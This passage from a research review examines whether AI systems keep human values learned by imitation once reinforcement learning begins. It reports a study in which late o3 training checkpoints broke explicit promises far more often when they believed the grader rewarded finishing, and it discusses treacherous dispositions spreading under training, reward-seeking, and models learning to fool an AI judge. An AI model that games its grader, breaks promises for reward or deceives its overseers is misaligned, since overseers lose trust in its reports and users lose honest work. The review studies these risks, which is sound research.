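where $y$ holds the known scores, $K$ the similarities among known actions, and $K_*$ the similarities between known and new ones. Suppose the learner knows that returning a phone scores +40 and stealing candy scores −40, measured from neutral, and treats the two as unrelated. Its prediction for stealing a wallet is then each known score times its similarity, added up. If it resembles a person, it might give stealing a wallet a similarity of 0.1 to returning the phone and 0.8 to stealing candy, and so predict −28. If it groups actions by the value of the object, the similarities might be 0.8 and 0.2, and it would predict +24. It would then try stealing the wallet.

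More humanlike models did better on most of the ten qualities. For morality, human likeness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with average reward on the new actions and −0.69 with the number of bad choices. For honesty, the correlations were weaker, at 0.41 and −0.29. More humanlike models did worse on difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find difficult.

During learning, more humanlike learners earned higher moral scores but also made slightly more bad choices (a correlation of 0.14). Wynn and colleagues explain that these learners chose more actions just under the cutoff and far fewer that people considered terrible.

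Twenty models differ in many ways besides how closely they resemble people, so the researchers also varied the similarities directly. Gradually moving each embedding model's similarities toward the human ones improved its results. A control learner given similarities based only on the length of each description made 594 bad moral choices in 1,000 rounds, while a learner with the human similarities made 38. In simulations, a fixed representation was worse than none when its human likeness fell below a certain level.

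This is reasonable evidence for a head start, but it comes from a small task with averaged ratings from English speakers in the United States. People's similarity judgments may also contain part of the answer, since people probably judge two thefts to be alike partly because both are wrong. When nine chatbots made the choices themselves, they made almost no bad ones, so human likeness could have had little effect, and its correlation with reward was only 0.10.

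In the formula, reversing the sign of every known score reverses every prediction, so a humanlike learner's head start lets it acquire the exact opposite of human morality just as efficiently. The feedback therefore has to supply the direction and make clear which concept it rewards. In the Deep Value Benchmark, models recognized people's values when told about them, but when examples fit both a value and a superficial feature, the models usually followed the feature.

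### Going beyond the demonstrators

Byrnes's larger worry is that developers will want abilities that no demonstrator has. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he asks how an AI could found innovative companies or invent new sciences, given that random actions would never succeed. He sees only two workable explanations. Either the AI imitates people who can do such things, or it uses what he calls consequentialism, searching for actions that bring about outcomes it wants.

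A search of this kind exploits whatever its objective leaves out. If the objective penalizes lying only when someone notices, the search finds lies that nobody notices. Byrnes concludes that a powerful consequentialist AI will be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it, and he thinks nobody yet knows how.

He then argues that imitation will stop providing protection on either path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If language models keep relying mainly on imitation, they will not get far enough beyond human data to become superintelligent, and a different kind of AI will eventually overtake them. If developers do push language models that far, they will do so by making them consequentialist. Byrnes expected the first outcome, but reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training language models, so the second deserves at least as much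 attention.

Byrnes argues that a model may copy what people know without copying how they learn. This is his answer to the objection that a good enough imitation of people should invent things because people do. He expects that a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people who each spent a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, would pick up the subject and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not the general ability to make sense of an entirely new field. He also imagines a sealed box in which AIs develop science for centuries. The AIs need some way to choose which new ideas to keep, and if they choose by success at a goal, selection for that goal will gradually replace what they learned from people.

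These are predictions about how learning generalizes, and Byrnes supports them with examples rather than measurements. An imitator could in principle copy a person who learns. Cohen and colleagues' candidate policies can depend on the whole history, so their proof holds even if the demonstrator changes completely along the way, provided its demanding assumptions are met.

Defenders of imitation can also question whether a consequentialist system would be ruthless. People plan, build companies and invent sciences, and most of them still care about others. A goal-directed system that starts with human concepts and dispositions might do the same. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social drives that restrain them, and that AI developers would have to supply an equivalent. He thinks there is probably a way to do this. The disagreement is largely about whether imitation already supplies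 enough of that restraint, and whether it would last.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Language models already go through goal-driven training after imitation, so researchers can observe what happens to the copied dispositions. *Foom & Doom 2* offers a simple picture of this process, which invented numbers make clearer. Suppose that after pre-training, 60% of a model's behavioral patterns are reliably kind, 3% are kind until betrayal is advantageous, and 37% are grumpy or incoherent. Training on human approval removes the last group but doesn't distinguish between the first two, so their ratio stays at 20 to 1. Training on task success favors the treacherous patterns if treachery helps the model succeed. If each round doubles the ratio of treacherous to reliably kind patterns, the treacherous ones make up about 62% of the total after five rounds.

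The conclusion depends on how often cheating is rewarded. Byrnes concedes that better-designed tasks could reduce the harm but doubts they could eliminate it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that trained for ability and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. Ordinary tests can't show this, because a model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers intend.

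They therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed AI models acting on the preferences, because the copies might then have simply imitated those models. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

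| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Promises broken when it supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. Across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later checkpoints also followed the grader more on average. Their choices between users' preferences and those of company leaders changed much less, so the models had not merely become easier to influence. The method also correctly identified whom several test models had been trained to please.

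The result is strong for this training run, but narrower than the promise test alone suggests. The tests were mostly about coding, the trend varied between them, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The early checkpoint had already undergone some reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show what imitation alone produced. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This shows that the outcome isn't inevitable, although it was a course project on one model, whose reinforcement learning may have been lighter.

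The o3 result is evidence against relying on copied values once reinforcement learning has begun, but not against pure imitation. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what an automatic scorer would reward, which isn't how an honest passenger normally decides whether to keep a promise. A model trained this way may also not stay close to any human demonstrator. The result doesn't suggest that the model lost the human concept of honesty, because its written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict before it broke the promise. A model can keep the head start it got from imitation even as the concept comes to have less influence on its behavior.

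Some evidence suggests a corresponding change inside other models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily cheated training environments differently from others, and that this distinction grows during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. The representation therefore helped cause the model's choices, and this influence grew out of a kind of scoring that the people who wrote its training text had mostly not experienced.

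### Why a trait spreads

Reward-seeking may spread because it is useful in many tasks. *Physics of RL* argues that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training setups and models. They offer it as a way to test qualitative arguments like the one in *Physics of RL*, which dominate discussion of how traits spread.

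Suppose training has 40 rounds and each round doubles the odds of any strategy that helped. Attending to the grader starts out a million times less likely than a habit suited to one environment, but it helps in every round, while the habit helps only when that environment comes up.

| Number of environments | Doublings for each local habit | Doublings for attention to the grader | Final odds of attention to the grader against a local habit |
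|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | About even |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | About 1,000 to 1 |

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, greater variety in training can also make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Developers usually add variety to make training generalize better, but doing so can also favor reward-seeking.

How common each disposition is before reinforcement learning still matters, and imitation largely determines this. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect in how dispositions from pre-training and early fine-tuning affect later reinforcement learning. A disposition that is already common produces more of the behavior that training can reward, so it tends to become more common. Starting with kindness learned from human text could help preserve it if it earns as much reward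 as its alternatives, but may only delay the change if ruthlessness earns more.

### Training a lasting character

Reinforcement learning can also reward good character directly. OpenAI reported that training on realistic scenarios calling for traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behavior more broadly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The model improved in areas outside its training and on general alignment tests, and it was better at resisting prompts that pushed it toward a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker in other models, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or because they had less room to improve.

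That supports the hope for a stable humanlike character, at least over short training runs. It also fits the earlier finding that maze training used the model's existing sense of success and failure. Later training can apparently build on what imitation provides. A defender of imitation can propose mixing character training into every later stage, so that the model interprets new experience through the values it already has, as people often do.

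A skeptic can answer that this kind of training depends on patterns in human text. A model told that it is honest tends to act honestly because writers who describe someone as honest usually go on to show that person behaving honestly. If writers had always shown that person lying, the same instruction would produce lies. As later training moves the model further from human text, developers have less reason to expect the description to keep producing the matching behavior. They could have a fixed AI judge check the model's character, but the model might learn to fool the judge if the training is strong, or drift anyway if it is weak. None of the experiments has run long enough to settle this.

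*Brain-inspired LLM alignment* also doubts that fine-tuning can confine a model to one dependable character, and points out that people keep finding prompts that break it. It proposes keeping pre-training as the source of the model's knowledge and adding separate outputs, each trained to judge one quality, such as honesty or harmlessness. The model would generate several possible next thoughts, each about a sentence long. A human-written formula would combine the judgments of each thought into a score, and the system would continue with the highest-scoring thought if its score was positive. Training these outputs would begin during pre-training, as soon as the model knew the relevant concepts.

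This design would build on what a model learns from imitation without assuming that this includes the values. It borrows from Byrnes's account of the brain, in which learned assessors feed an innate steering system. However, the labels for training the judges would come from other AI systems rather than from anything like hunger or affection. If those labels were wrong about what honesty requires, the judges would learn the mistake. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and its first planned step is to build a generator for the training data.
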